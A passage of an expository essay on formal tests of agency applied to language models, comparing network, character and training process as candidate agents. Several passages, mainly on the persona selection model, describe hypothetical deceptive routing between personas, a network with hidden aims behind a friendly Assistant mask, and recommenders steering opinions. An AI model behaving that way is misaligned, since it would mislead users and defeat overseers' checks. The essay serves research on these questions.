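# Formal tests for agency applied to language models: is the agent the character or the network?

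## Networks, characters and the candidates for agency

In philosophy and artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions that can be used to test whether a system is an agent, based on what it observes and what it does. These tests are awkward to apply to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because it is unclear what counts as the system. When a chatbot books a flight, the goal seems to belong to a helpful assistant with a name and a manner, but what runs on the computer is a neural network that computes probabilities for pieces of text. The assistant, the network, both or neither might have goals, and if both do, their goals might differ.

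### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, called the context, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities (sampling), appends it to the context, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. A reply of a hundred words takes more than a hundred rounds. Anything kept between rounds can be recomputed from the text.

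The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights during training and normally don't change them afterwards. The weights are therefore the same for a chatbot's tenth reply as for its first, and any difference in how it behaves comes from the longer context or from random sampling.

Training comes in two phases. In pretraining, developers run the network over a large body of human writing and, at each position, adjust the weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is −log P(actual next token), which is about 0.51 if the network gave that token a probability of 0.6 and about 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. People wrote all this text beforehand, so the network's outputs can't change what it receives next. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that,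 without a loop from output back to input, pretraining gives a network no incentive to model the consequences of its own outputs.

In post-training, unlike pretraining, developers work mostly with dialogues between a user and a character labelled the Assistant. The network is still trained partly by imitating example replies, and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network produces a whole reply, or a long series of actions such as editing files and running programs. A person or an automatic check scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Whereas pretraining minimises an average penalty over a fixed text, reinforcement learning maximises an expected score over text that the network itself has produced, so an early token can raise the score through its effect on what comes a thousand tokens later.

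Pretraining alone can enable a network to write characters with conflicting goals. Suppose the context is a murder story that ends with "Inspector Varga turned the wet umbrella over in her hands. She decided to". Probable continuations have her question the porter or lock the hotel doors. A page later, the story reaches "From the landing, Lenz saw what she was holding. He decided to". Now the probable continuations have him slip out through the kitchen or hide his coat in another guest's room. Varga wants the culprit caught and Lenz wants to get away, yet the same weights computed both sentences by the same operation, within one context. A network that gave Lenz only foolish plans would predict crime fiction less accurately.

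Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, had a pretrained network continue a story about Linda, who wants a reference for a senior job, and her ex-colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. In the continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference and her chances fade. To write this, the network needs some model of what each character believes and wants.

### Four candidates

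If a test for agency comes out positive on such a system, at least four things could be the agent.

1. The network across all contexts. This is one set of weights, taken as a policy: a rule that gives the probability of each action (here, each next token) in each situation (here, any text whatever). A goal at this level would have to show up in detective stories, tax advice and computer code alike.
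2. The network running in one context. These are the same weights at work on a single conversation or task, with the text so far as their memory.
3. The character. Varga is one, Lenz is another, and so is the Assistant, the character that an AI company trains its network to produce by default. Some writers say "simulacrum" or "persona" instead. One context can hold several characters, and a character lasts only as long as the text keeps it going.
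4. The training process together with its product. This is the procedure that adjusts the weights plus the network that comes out of it. Over the months of training this larger system does respond to the effects of outputs, whatever may be true of the finished network on its own.

Other writers have drawn similar distinctions. *The Artificial Self* treats the instance, the model and the persona as alternative boundaries for an AI's identity, and considers many of the options coherent. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, whose identity follows the memory thread of a conversation. He rejects the view that users are talking to the abstract model or to a piece of hardware.

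Hardware is a poor guide to identifying the agent. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has pointed out that ten exchanges in one chat may run on ten copies of the model in ten data centres, and he concludes that the lasting companion in the chat is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that Birch has looked for the character in the wrong place. They locate it in the exchange between user and network, which the shared text preserves, and on their account it doesn't matter how many machines ran the model.

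### Simulators and role play

The distinction between network and character became widely known among AI researchers in September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, through the online essay "Simulators" by the pseudonymous writer janus. In the essay's terms, the network is a simulator and the characters are simulacra. Asvin G. and Lindsey summarize the view as holding that a language model can run any of the characters latent in its training data and has no particular identity of its own.

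Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, turned this into a recommended way of speaking. The simple version is that a chatbot plays a character, much as an actor does. Their more careful version is that it never settles on one character at all, and they explain this with the game of twenty questions. Ask a chatbot to think of an object, question it for a while, then give up and have it reveal the answer. Then have the program generate that last reply again. Sometimes a different object comes out, equally consistent with every earlier answer, so there was no chosen object, only a range of possibilities that each answer narrowed. They think the same holds for the role: what exists at any moment is a probability distribution over characters who could have spoken the text so far. (They note an easy way round this. A chatbot that first writes its object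 down in a hidden monologue has committed to it, and many present-day assistants do write such monologues.)

They concluded that a character can play the part of someone with beliefs and aims, but the simulator "has no agency of its own" and no goals, not even simulated ones. They inferred this from how pretraining works, and had no test for agency that could have given the opposite result. They also limited the claim in two ways. If a chatbot can send email or spend money, they wrote, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot. They were also writing about networks fresh from pretraining, and warned that the line between simulator and simulacra might begin to break down after reinforcement learning. Nearly every assistant now in use has gone through reinforcement learning, so the second limit covers most of the cases people care about.

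### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, took up the case of post-trained models. They say their main idea is not new. They named it, gathered the evidence and asked how far it holds.

In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence about which hypotheses are right. If developers train the network to give reply y to prompt x, the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have said y gain weight and the others lose it. Post-training therefore narrows the distribution, and the context of a particular conversation narrows it further. On this account, to predict what an AI assistant will do, one should ask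 what the Assistant, as the network models it, would do.

In symbols, the update resembles Bayes's rule: P(h | x, y) is proportional to P(y | x, h) · P(h), where h is a hypothesis about the Assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network starts with 1% on a malicious Assistant and 99% on a conscientious one, and that on an ordinary coding request the malicious one would plant a security hole half the time and the conscientious one 1% of the time. A single training example with a planted hole raises "malicious" from 1% to about 34%. The authors use this kind of update to explain why networks trained to write insecure code go on to express wishes to harm people. If the user had asked for insecure code, both Assistants would have supplied it, and the example would be almost no evidence about the Assistant's character.

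The authors don't claim that the same Assistant appears in every conversation or that the network always stays in character. They accept that post-training teaches new skills, and they leave open whether fully understanding the Assistant would mean fully understanding the AI system.

That last question is about agency. By agency they mean, roughly, that a system prefers some futures to others, works out what its actions would lead to, and acts to bring about the futures it prefers. They lay out a spectrum of answers to whether all the agency an AI assistant shows belongs to the Assistant character.

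On one extreme view, the network has aims of its own, possibly alien ones, and produces the Assistant because doing so happens to serve them. AI researchers have drawn this network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask that represents the Assistant. If this view is right, knowing the Assistant's character would not be enough to predict the system's behavior, because the network might stop acting as the Assistant in unusual circumstances.

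At the other end of the range of views, the network is like an operating system or the physics of a simulated world. It runs the Assistant character but has no goals of its own. Post-training may add small mechanisms to the network, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but any goal-seeking in the output belongs to the character.

The authors place the router between these candidates. Suppose a company trains its network to keep users engaged. The network might learn several Assistant personas, a running estimate of how bored the user is, and a mechanism that switches personas when the estimate rises. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of the personas cared about it. Routing can also produce deception when no character is lying. Suppose a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developers train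 it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case Bob's denials are sincere, so a test that examined each character separately would find nothing wrong with either.

Some views place another character behind the Assistant. An actor persona might be playing the Assistant, either faithfully or in a way that uses the role to pursue its own goals. Or the network might be generating a story in which a helpful assistant slowly goes bad. The change would then come from the plot rather than from a plan the Assistant had made.

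Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect agency to lie mostly in personas. First, post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new and mainly draw out what the network learned in pretraining. Second, a network that can already model thousands of goal-seeking people can use that ability to fit the training data, so training would be more likely to reuse it than to build a second kind of agency. They acknowledge that the evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They also grant that agency without personas is possible. Networks that started from random weights, with no human games to imitate, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, and no character could have been involved.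 The argument from reuse becomes weaker the more post-training resembles that kind of training.

*The persona selection model* describes experiments, some on text outside the Assistant's turns, but concludes that overall they do little to decide between the views. In a short summary for general readers under the same title, Anthropic says it is less confident about whether post-training also gives the network goals beyond producing plausible text, and whether the persona selection model will stay accurate as post-training grows longer and more intensive. The post's list of open problems includes what exactly a persona is and how anyone would notice non-persona agency if it emerged. One commenter on the post doubted that the choice between character and network would survive, arguing that heavy reinforcement learning makes a network so unlike a text predictor that "the Assistant" and "the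 network" stop being separate things.

Lindsey's later paper with Asvin G. gives that doubt some support. They suggest that post-training moves a network from simulating the Assistant towards enacting it, meaning that the network treats its outputs as actions that will shape its future inputs. They had five post-trained networks reply to the same prompts, then measured each network's entropy, the spread of its probabilities over the next token, as it processed the replies from all five. Every network had its lowest entropy on its own replies. In tests on a Llama model, the version before post-training showed no such gap, and the post-trained version had its lowest entropy on text it had written as the default Assistant. Post-training therefore does change something in the relation between network and Assistant. But lower entropy on a network's own text does not amount to having a goal, and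 in one family of networks the effect had already appeared after training on example replies, before any reinforcement learning.

### The intentional stance

Marks and colleagues say their discussion is informal because no well-established definition of agency exists. The formal definitions are attempts to supply one, and most of them start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Taking this stance towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. People do this with one another, and chess players do it with chess programs because tracing the electronics would be hopeless. Dennett also made the stronger claim that where the stance works well enough, there is no further fact about whether the beliefs and desires are real.

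"Well enough" has a fairly exact meaning. As Keeling and Street present the criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than a record of every physical detail, and a system has mental states if attributing them allows efficient, accurate and robust prediction of what it does. They argue that the characters in chatbot conversations plausibly meet it, but leave open whether Dennett was right about minds in general.

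Keeling and Street compare chatbots to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Attributing wishes to the queen and the bard helps an onlooker predict the game. Even so, Keeling and Street deny that the characters have minds, because a simpler and more robust explanation needs only the minds of the two players. They reject the parallel conclusion for chatbots, that the network has a mind and the character has none, though someone who took the shoggoth view would accept it. By the stance's standard, an onlooker should prefer the description that predicts best for the effort it takes to use, and people disagree about which description that is for a language model.

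Three families of formal definitions replace an observer's judgement with a calculation. Under the causal definition, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects and it had the chance to learn of the difference. In agent-versus-device inference, a system is an agent if a goal explains its behaviour better than a direct rule from inputs to outputs does. Measures of goal-directedness give a score instead of a yes or no answer, based on how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random choice does.

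## The causal definition: agents would act differently if their actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, mainly at the AI company DeepMind, proposed the causal definition in *Discovering Agents* (2022), which says that agents "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way". They start from Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent. Suppose a firm charges ten euros because that price brings in the most profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm found out, it would charge something else. Profit is the reason for the price, and the evidence is that the firm would change the price if a different one became more profitable. To test this, someone has to change how prices affect sales and see what the firm does, because its current price alone doesn't show how it would respond. The definition therefore needs a precise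 way to describe such experiments.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that changing A while holding the other variables fixed would change B. The variables with arrows into B are its parents, and B's mechanism is the rule that gives the probability of each value of B for every setting of its parents.

*Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, uses a lawn sprinkler as an example. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.3. The grass turns green with probability 1 if the sprinkler is on and 0.3 if it is off. Overall, the grass is green with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

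A neighbour who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 0.3 to 0.3/0.51, or about 0.59. If she paints the grass green herself, she learns nothing about the sprinkler, and the probability stays at 0.3. To calculate the effect of an intervention, one replaces the mechanism of the variable being changed and leaves the others as they are. Turning the sprinkler on by hand, written do(sprinkler = on), replaces "on with probability 0.3" with "always on", and the grass is then certain to turn green. The probabilities alone would not give this answer, because they fit equally well with a graph whose arrow runs from the grass to the sprinkler.

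*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable's value, from soft ones, which replace the rule that determines it. Putting the sprinkler on a timer that turned it on with probability 0.6 would be a soft intervention, and it would raise the chance of green grass to 0.72.

Now suppose Mr Jones wants a green lawn and decides each day whether to turn on the sprinkler. If someone secretly replaces the grass with a variety that needs less water, he will water it as before. If he hears about the new grass first, he may water less. The change to the lawn is the same in both cases, but he can adapt his policy to it only in the second. An ordinary causal graph cannot represent this difference.

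### Object-level and mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues represent it by adding a second layer of variables, an approach they adapted from Hammond and colleagues' work on games. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as whether the sprinkler is on today or whether the grass is green tomorrow. Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism variable, written Ṽ, that determines how V depends on its object-level parents. Mr Jones's watering policy is the mechanism variable for the sprinkler, and the type of grass is part of the mechanism variable for the lawn's colour.

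An intervention on an object-level variable comes after every agent has settled on a policy, so no agent can adapt its policy to it. A mechanism intervention changes how the world works and gives the system a chance to learn of the change before it acts. Arrows between mechanism variables can form a loop, because in a game each player's policy can depend on the other's, but arrows between object-level variables are not allowed to.

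Causal models don't usually include arrows between mechanisms, because researchers normally assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in Nepal as in the Netherlands, even though their altitudes differ. Mr Jones's policy, however, depends on how grass responds to water. An agent therefore appears in a causal model as a mechanism that responds to other mechanisms.

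### The mouse on the ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides to the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The object-level graph is D → X → U. The mechanism variable X̃ holds the slipperiness p, Ũ holds the cheese probability q, and D̃ is the mouse's rule for choosing.

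If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. The probability is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for choosing left. The difference between the two probabilities is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which here is 0.4. It changes sign if either p or q crosses one half, but not if both do.

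| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

When p is 0.25, the mouse usually ends up opposite to where it aimed, so it should aim left to reach the cheese on the right. If experimenters hold q at 0.9, change p from 0.75 to 0.25, give the mouse time to find out, and see it switch from right to left, they have discovered an arrow from X̃ to D̃. If they hold p at 0.75 and move the cheese, they discover an arrow from Ũ to D̃. If they had made the ice only a little worse, by lowering p to 0.6, they would have seen no switch, because aiming right would still be the best choice. So a failure to adapt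 is evidence against agency only if the change gave the system a reason to adapt.

### From experiments to a graph with decisions and goals

Algorithm 1 of *Discovering Agents* applies this procedure to every ordered pair of variables, both object-level and mechanism. For each pair, it fixes all the other variables by intervention, varies the first variable, and checks whether the probabilities of the second change. If they change under any setting of the fixed variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has six variables and so thirty ordered pairs, for which the algorithm draws seven arrows: two along the chain D → X → U, one from each mechanism variable to its own object-level variable, and the two into D̃.

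The mouse's rule responds to both slipperiness and cheese, so the two look alike so far. But the mouse wants cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a means of getting it. Algorithm 1 separates these two kinds of wanting with two tests, each of which cuts some variables off from their direct causes. Experimenters cut a variable off by changing its mechanism so that its probabilities stay the same whatever values its direct causes take. The mouse must be able to learn about the cut, as it must about any other mechanism intervention.

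One test is to cut the links from a possible goal to everything downstream of it. For position, this means making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, for example by having a machine deliver cheese half the time wherever the mouse is standing. Right and left are then equally good whatever the ice is like, so the mouse has no reason to respond to p. The effect of X̃ on D̃ disappears because position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has nothing downstream of it in this graph, so there are no links to cut, and the effect of Ũ on D̃ remains.

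The other test stops the choice from affecting the outcome. Suppose a wind now blows the mouse into the right-hand square three times out of four, whichever way it sets off. Every rule for choosing a direction does equally well, so moving the cheese should no longer change the mouse's rule. If the rule still changes, something other than the consequences must be changing it. For example, suppose a ball replaces the mouse, and a careless experimenter tilts the board to the left whenever he moves the cheese to the left. The ball's starting direction would follow the cheese even after it stopped affecting where the ball ended up, so the ball is not making a decision.

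Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from W̃ to Ṽ terminal if W̃'s effect on Ṽ survives at least one way of cutting W off from its downstream variables and vanishes under every way of cutting V off from its own downstream variables. Wherever there is a terminal arrow from W̃ to Ṽ, Algorithm 2 labels V a decision and W a utility, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. It labels all other variables as chance. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable. In a simple chain of causes with no arrows between its mechanisms, it finds no decisions, utilities or agent.

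This kind of graph can overturn a safety argument. Everitt and others had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. In the object-level graph, the user's later opinion has no effect on the reward, so the recommender seems to gain nothing by pushing people towards extreme opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that if developers fit the user model to past clicks, then the way people's opinions respond to recommendations shapes the model, the model shapes the reward, and the reward shapes the recommender's policy. If people became easier to sway, the policy would change. By the causal definition, the recommender is therefore influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, which the object-level graph alone does not show.

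### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of *Discovering Agents* states when the two algorithms give the right answer. It needs five assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. Every agent has at least one decision that can affect something it wants. Each agent's decisions and wants form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
2. Agents always choose the best policy available to them, in every situation and however the experimenters change the mechanisms.
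3. If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way they like.

Under these assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers the true graph, including which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which agent each belongs to.

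The proof constructs an experiment with a real decision D, something U that the agent wants, and a path of arrows from D to U. The experimenters make each variable on the path copy the one before, so U is 1 exactly when D is 1, and a perfect optimiser sets D to 1. They then reverse the last link, so that U is 1 exactly when D is 0, and the agent switches to 0. This reveals the arrow from Ũ to D̃. If they next cut D off from its effects, all policies are equally good, the agent keeps its usual one, and the arrow disappears, as a terminal arrow should.

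The theorem assumes a world that already contains perfect optimisers among passive mechanisms, and it shows that experiments can tell which are which. It does not prove that everything with a terminal arrow leading into it is an agent, because the fourth assumption rules out the exceptions. Some of the same researchers later made this restriction explicit. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, offers necessary and sufficient criteria only for ideal game-theoretic players. The abstract of the journal version, reprinted in 2024 as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, also includes a qualification missing from the 2022 abstract, that the algorithm needs the variables to be given and certain assumptions to hold.

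The assumption about ties matters for real systems. Suppose the wind decides where the mouse ends up, but the mouse still sets off towards the cheese out of habit. Because its rule still responds to where the cheese is after its choice has stopped mattering, the arrow fails the test. Algorithm 2 then labels the mouse's choice as chance, even though the mouse hunts for cheese competently whenever its choice does matter. A language model could fail in the same way if it kept tailoring its answers to a user's aims after learning that nobody would read the answers.

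Kenton and colleagues also give looser conditions under which the method should find every decision, but with some false positives. The variables must include the goal or something on the way to it, and the goal must matter enough to shape the behaviour. Some available experiment must change which policy is best, and the system must be able to respond to that experiment. The habitual mouse meets all four conditions, but the method would still miss its decision, so the looser version also seems to need an assumption about ties.

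The algorithms can also miss an agent that gets what it wants only through other agents' reactions. Suppose Red's action affects Blue's payoff but not Red's own, while Blue's action affects Red's. Red might benefit from being known to reward Blue for favours, since Blue's policy responds to Red's. The first assumption excludes this case, and the algorithms wrongly label both Red's action and Red's payoff as chance variables. Agents that share a goal also violate this assumption.

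### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any agent could. In the causal graph, the size of the rock affects the flow of water, and the width of the pipe belongs to the mechanism for the flow. If experimenters widen the pipe, water runs round the rock. The rock's size does not change in response, so no arrow leads into its mechanism, and the rock is not an agent.

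If a plumber had cut the rock to fit the pipe, a wider pipe would have led to a bigger rock. The agent would then be the plumber and the rock together, just as a thermostat counts as an agent only together with the people who designed it.

The rock example shows the risk of judging language models from transcripts. A chatbot's reply may suit the user's purpose perfectly, but that fit alone is no better evidence of a goal than the rock's. To test for a goal, a researcher would have to change what the reply brings about, give the system a chance to learn of the change, and see whether its replies change too.

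Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) revise the definition in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They keep the mechanism variables but treat a utility as a function of what happens, not as another variable in the graph. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, separate variables for their utilities would be linked by logic, not cause, which a causal graph can't represent properly. In the revised version, a mechanism counts as an agent for a given utility function if, under every setting of the other mechanisms, it is a policy that someone rationally pursuing that utility could choose. The rock now counts as an agent for a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, because every policy is then optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for something whose behaviour also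 differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes the rock.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, a coarser description that groups several variables into one can't turn them into a non-trivial agent if their mechanisms all stay fixed whatever else changes. Every intervention in the coarser description must correspond to some intervention in the detailed one, and the coarser description must keep every distinction in the grouped variable's direct causes. A character is a coarser description of what a network does, so a character could adapt while nothing beneath it does only if one of these conditions failed.

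### Does the world come divided into policies and mechanisms?

Everything so far assumes that someone has already sorted the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. Ryan Carey, who worked with Hammond and colleagues on causal games, objected to this in a comment under zac_kenton's post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which announced the paper. He wrote that the definition works well on a graph that is already sorted, but a physical system isn't. Someone must first decide what counts as a policy, and then whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of the action's influence on the world. It has to be a representation because an action can't cause the policy that produced it, which came earlier.

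Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He also asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle would have to be. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition brings some conceptual clarity, but mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

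Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the formalism relies on the division. He replied that a repeated game supplies it naturally, and pointed to an appendix that he thought the paper should have highlighted more. In the appendix, a program repeatedly pulls one of several levers (X) and receives a payout (U). Its policy in the second round depends on which lever it pulled in the first round and the payout it received, and that payout depended on the payout rule. An ordinary causal path therefore runs forwards in time from the first-round payout rule, through the first-round payout, to the second-round policy.

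The appendix then simplifies this graph by dropping the first-round lever and payout, which turns the path into a direct arrow from the payout rule to the later policy. Next, it merges the two payout rules into one variable and the two policies into another, which gives the mechanised graph. Observing the merged policy means observing the second-round policy, while intervening on a merged variable means changing it in both rounds. The arrow from the payout rule Ũ to the policy X̃ is terminal, and Algorithm 2 correctly labels the lever as a decision and the payout as a utility.

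The mouse example works the same way. Suppose experimenters put the mouse on the ice repeatedly, and it can learn only from earlier trials. Its policy is what it does once its learning has settled, though measuring that policy exactly would take infinitely many trials. Changing the ice on every trial is a mechanism intervention. Pushing the mouse on a single later trial is an object-level intervention, which it can't prepare for.

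This answers part of Carey's objection well. The arrow from consequences to policy is shorthand for a forward path through past experience, so it doesn't run backwards in time as it seemed to. It is enough to check whether the later policy follows the mechanism, without finding a representation inside the ant or judging its accuracy. The repeated game also gives a usable rule for sorting variables into object-level ones, which describe what happens within a round, and mechanisms, which hold across rounds.

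But the reply assumes that someone already knows the object-level variables and where each round begins and ends. A programmer wrote the rounds into the lever-pulling program, but nobody did this for the ant. Everitt traced the spinal reflex to a decision by evolution, since humans would have evolved a different reflex in a different kind of world, and he said the same of the ant. The rounds are then generations, and the system that adapts is the evolving species, not the ant on the battlefield. He hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and do not merely inherit their agency from the process that made them. Humans would qualify, since they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. At that point he had only half-developed thoughts about how to define the notion.

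*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, including Everitt, says that the earlier work left undefined what makes a variable a mechanism. Its example is a mouse that sees where the cheese is and walks to it. If a modeller treats the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, the mouse has one fixed rule, "go where the cheese is", no mechanism responds to another, and the algorithm finds no agent. If the modeller treats the location as a mechanism, the mouse changes its policy whenever the cheese moves, and the algorithm finds an agent. The causal facts are essentially the same in both models. The repeated game can decide between them if the cheese moves on every trial, since its location is then something that happens within a round. If the cheese stays put for a month at a time, its location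 looks more like a mechanism.

The result depends on a modeller's choices, but that does not make it a matter of opinion. In the discussion under *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, one participant argues that any two experimenters will get the same results once there are definite procedures for measuring and setting each variable. That seems right, so Carey's questions have answers once someone has fixed the variables and the rounds. The repeated game can't provide a reason to fix them one way rather than another. Everitt said that the main value of the work was conceptual clarification, and that it was almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms existed.

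With a language model, however, the choice of variables and rounds is itself in dispute. A round could be one token, one reply, one conversation or one episode of reinforcement learning. Suppose the Assistant stops using the search tool after reading a message in its context that the tool now returns false results. If each conversation is a round, the message is one more input to a fixed rule, like the sight of the cheese, but if each reply is a round, the message reports that a mechanism has changed, and the Assistant has adapted its policy to the change.

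## Fixed weights, training and adaptation within a conversation

A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is cold. If an electrician rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, and the room will get colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat on its own is not an agent under their definition. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

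Kenton and colleagues say much the same of reinforcement learning. Once training stops, a program that has learned to play a game usually keeps one policy. If someone swaps the functions of two buttons, the program keeps pressing the same buttons as before, although retraining after the swap would have given it a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the learned policy. They grant that it may seem inconvenient to consider where a system came from, but they think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

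The weights of a language model are normally frozen during use too. By analogy, the training process would be the agent, and a chatbot would be no more of an agent than a thermostat is. But a thermostat cannot detect a change in what its heater does. A chatbot that controls the heating can read that the heater now cools the room, and it will then probably leave the heater off on cold days. Whether this is a change of policy depends on how "policy" is defined.

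### A lever, a lamp and three candidate policies

In a hypothetical text adventure game, a program keeps track of a lighthouse and prints what happens, while a language model writes the moves of Edda, the keeper, who wants the lamp lit. Pushing a lever up lights the lamp and pushing it down puts it out, until an engineer reverses the lever and the game prints a message describing the change. The network gives "up" a probability of 0.95 as Edda's next move before the message and 0.05 after it (these numbers are invented). In the notation of the causal definition, D is the position of the lever, L is whether the lamp is lit, L̃ is how the lamp responds to the lever, and D̃ is the policy. The engineer has changed L̃, and the question is whether D̃ changes in response.

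If the policy is the network's whole map from contexts to tokens, the reversal does not change it. Before the engineer arrived, the map already gave "up" a probability of 0.95 in contexts without the message and 0.05 in contexts with it. The reversal changes only which part of the map the game uses, so there is no arrow from L̃ to D̃ and therefore no agent by this test.

If the policy is the choice of move given everything that has happened in the game so far, it changes from mostly "up" to mostly "down", so there is an arrow. To find out whether Edda is making a decision, an experimenter also has to stop the lever from affecting the lamp. Suppose the game announces in one run that a timer now keeps the lamp lit nine nights in ten whatever the lever does, and in another that the timer lights it one night in ten. If Edda's choice is the same under both timers, its earlier choices followed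 the lever's effect on the lamp, and the arrow is terminal. The lever is then a decision and the lit lamp is its goal.

The lamp is identified as the goal partly because the graph contains nothing downstream of it. Suppose a modeller adds a variable for whether ships reach the harbour, and an announcement in the game says that ships now steer by radio and ignore the lamp. If Edda stops caring which way the lever works, the lamp was only a means. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermometer. A modeller who includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings finds a designer choosing a blueprint for the sake of accuracy. If the modeller leaves out accuracy, the designer's goal appears to be a certain kind of thermometer. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. They consider all three descriptions reasonable,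 each relative to its frame, the set of variables chosen to describe the system.

If the policy is the weights, only further training can change it, not anything that happens during the game. Suppose developers train the network on the lighthouse game and score each game by whether the lamp is lit at dawn. Training with the lever reversed would produce weights that favour "down". If they scored games on spelling instead, the weights would depend on what the judge counts as good spelling, not on how the lever works. The score is therefore the goal, and lighting the lamp was only a way to raise it.

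In pretraining, the goal is the prediction score, because if the keepers in the training text had pushed their levers down, training would have produced weights that make "down" more probable. The lamp isn't even a means to that goal, since the network's output affects only the score and can't affect any lamp.

| What counts as the policy | What the reversal changes | Agent, if any | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
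| The network's whole map from contexts to tokens | Nothing | None | None |
| The choice of move in this context | The probability of "up", from 0.95 to 0.05 | Edda, or the network running in this context | A lit lamp |
| The weights | Nothing, until developers retrain with the reversed lever | The training process together with the network | The reward, or in pretraining the prediction score |

All three verdicts apply the definition correctly. Only the choice in context makes the lamp a goal, and even then the same probabilities describe both Edda and the network running her game. Telling those two apart would therefore take a different kind of test.

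### Is a message in the context a change to the world?

One objection is that the message about the lever is an ordinary input. On this view, the network applies the same fixed rule to new text, and calling the result a new policy is like saying that a mouse changes its policy whenever it sees the cheese in a different place. A mechanism intervention is supposed to change how the world works.

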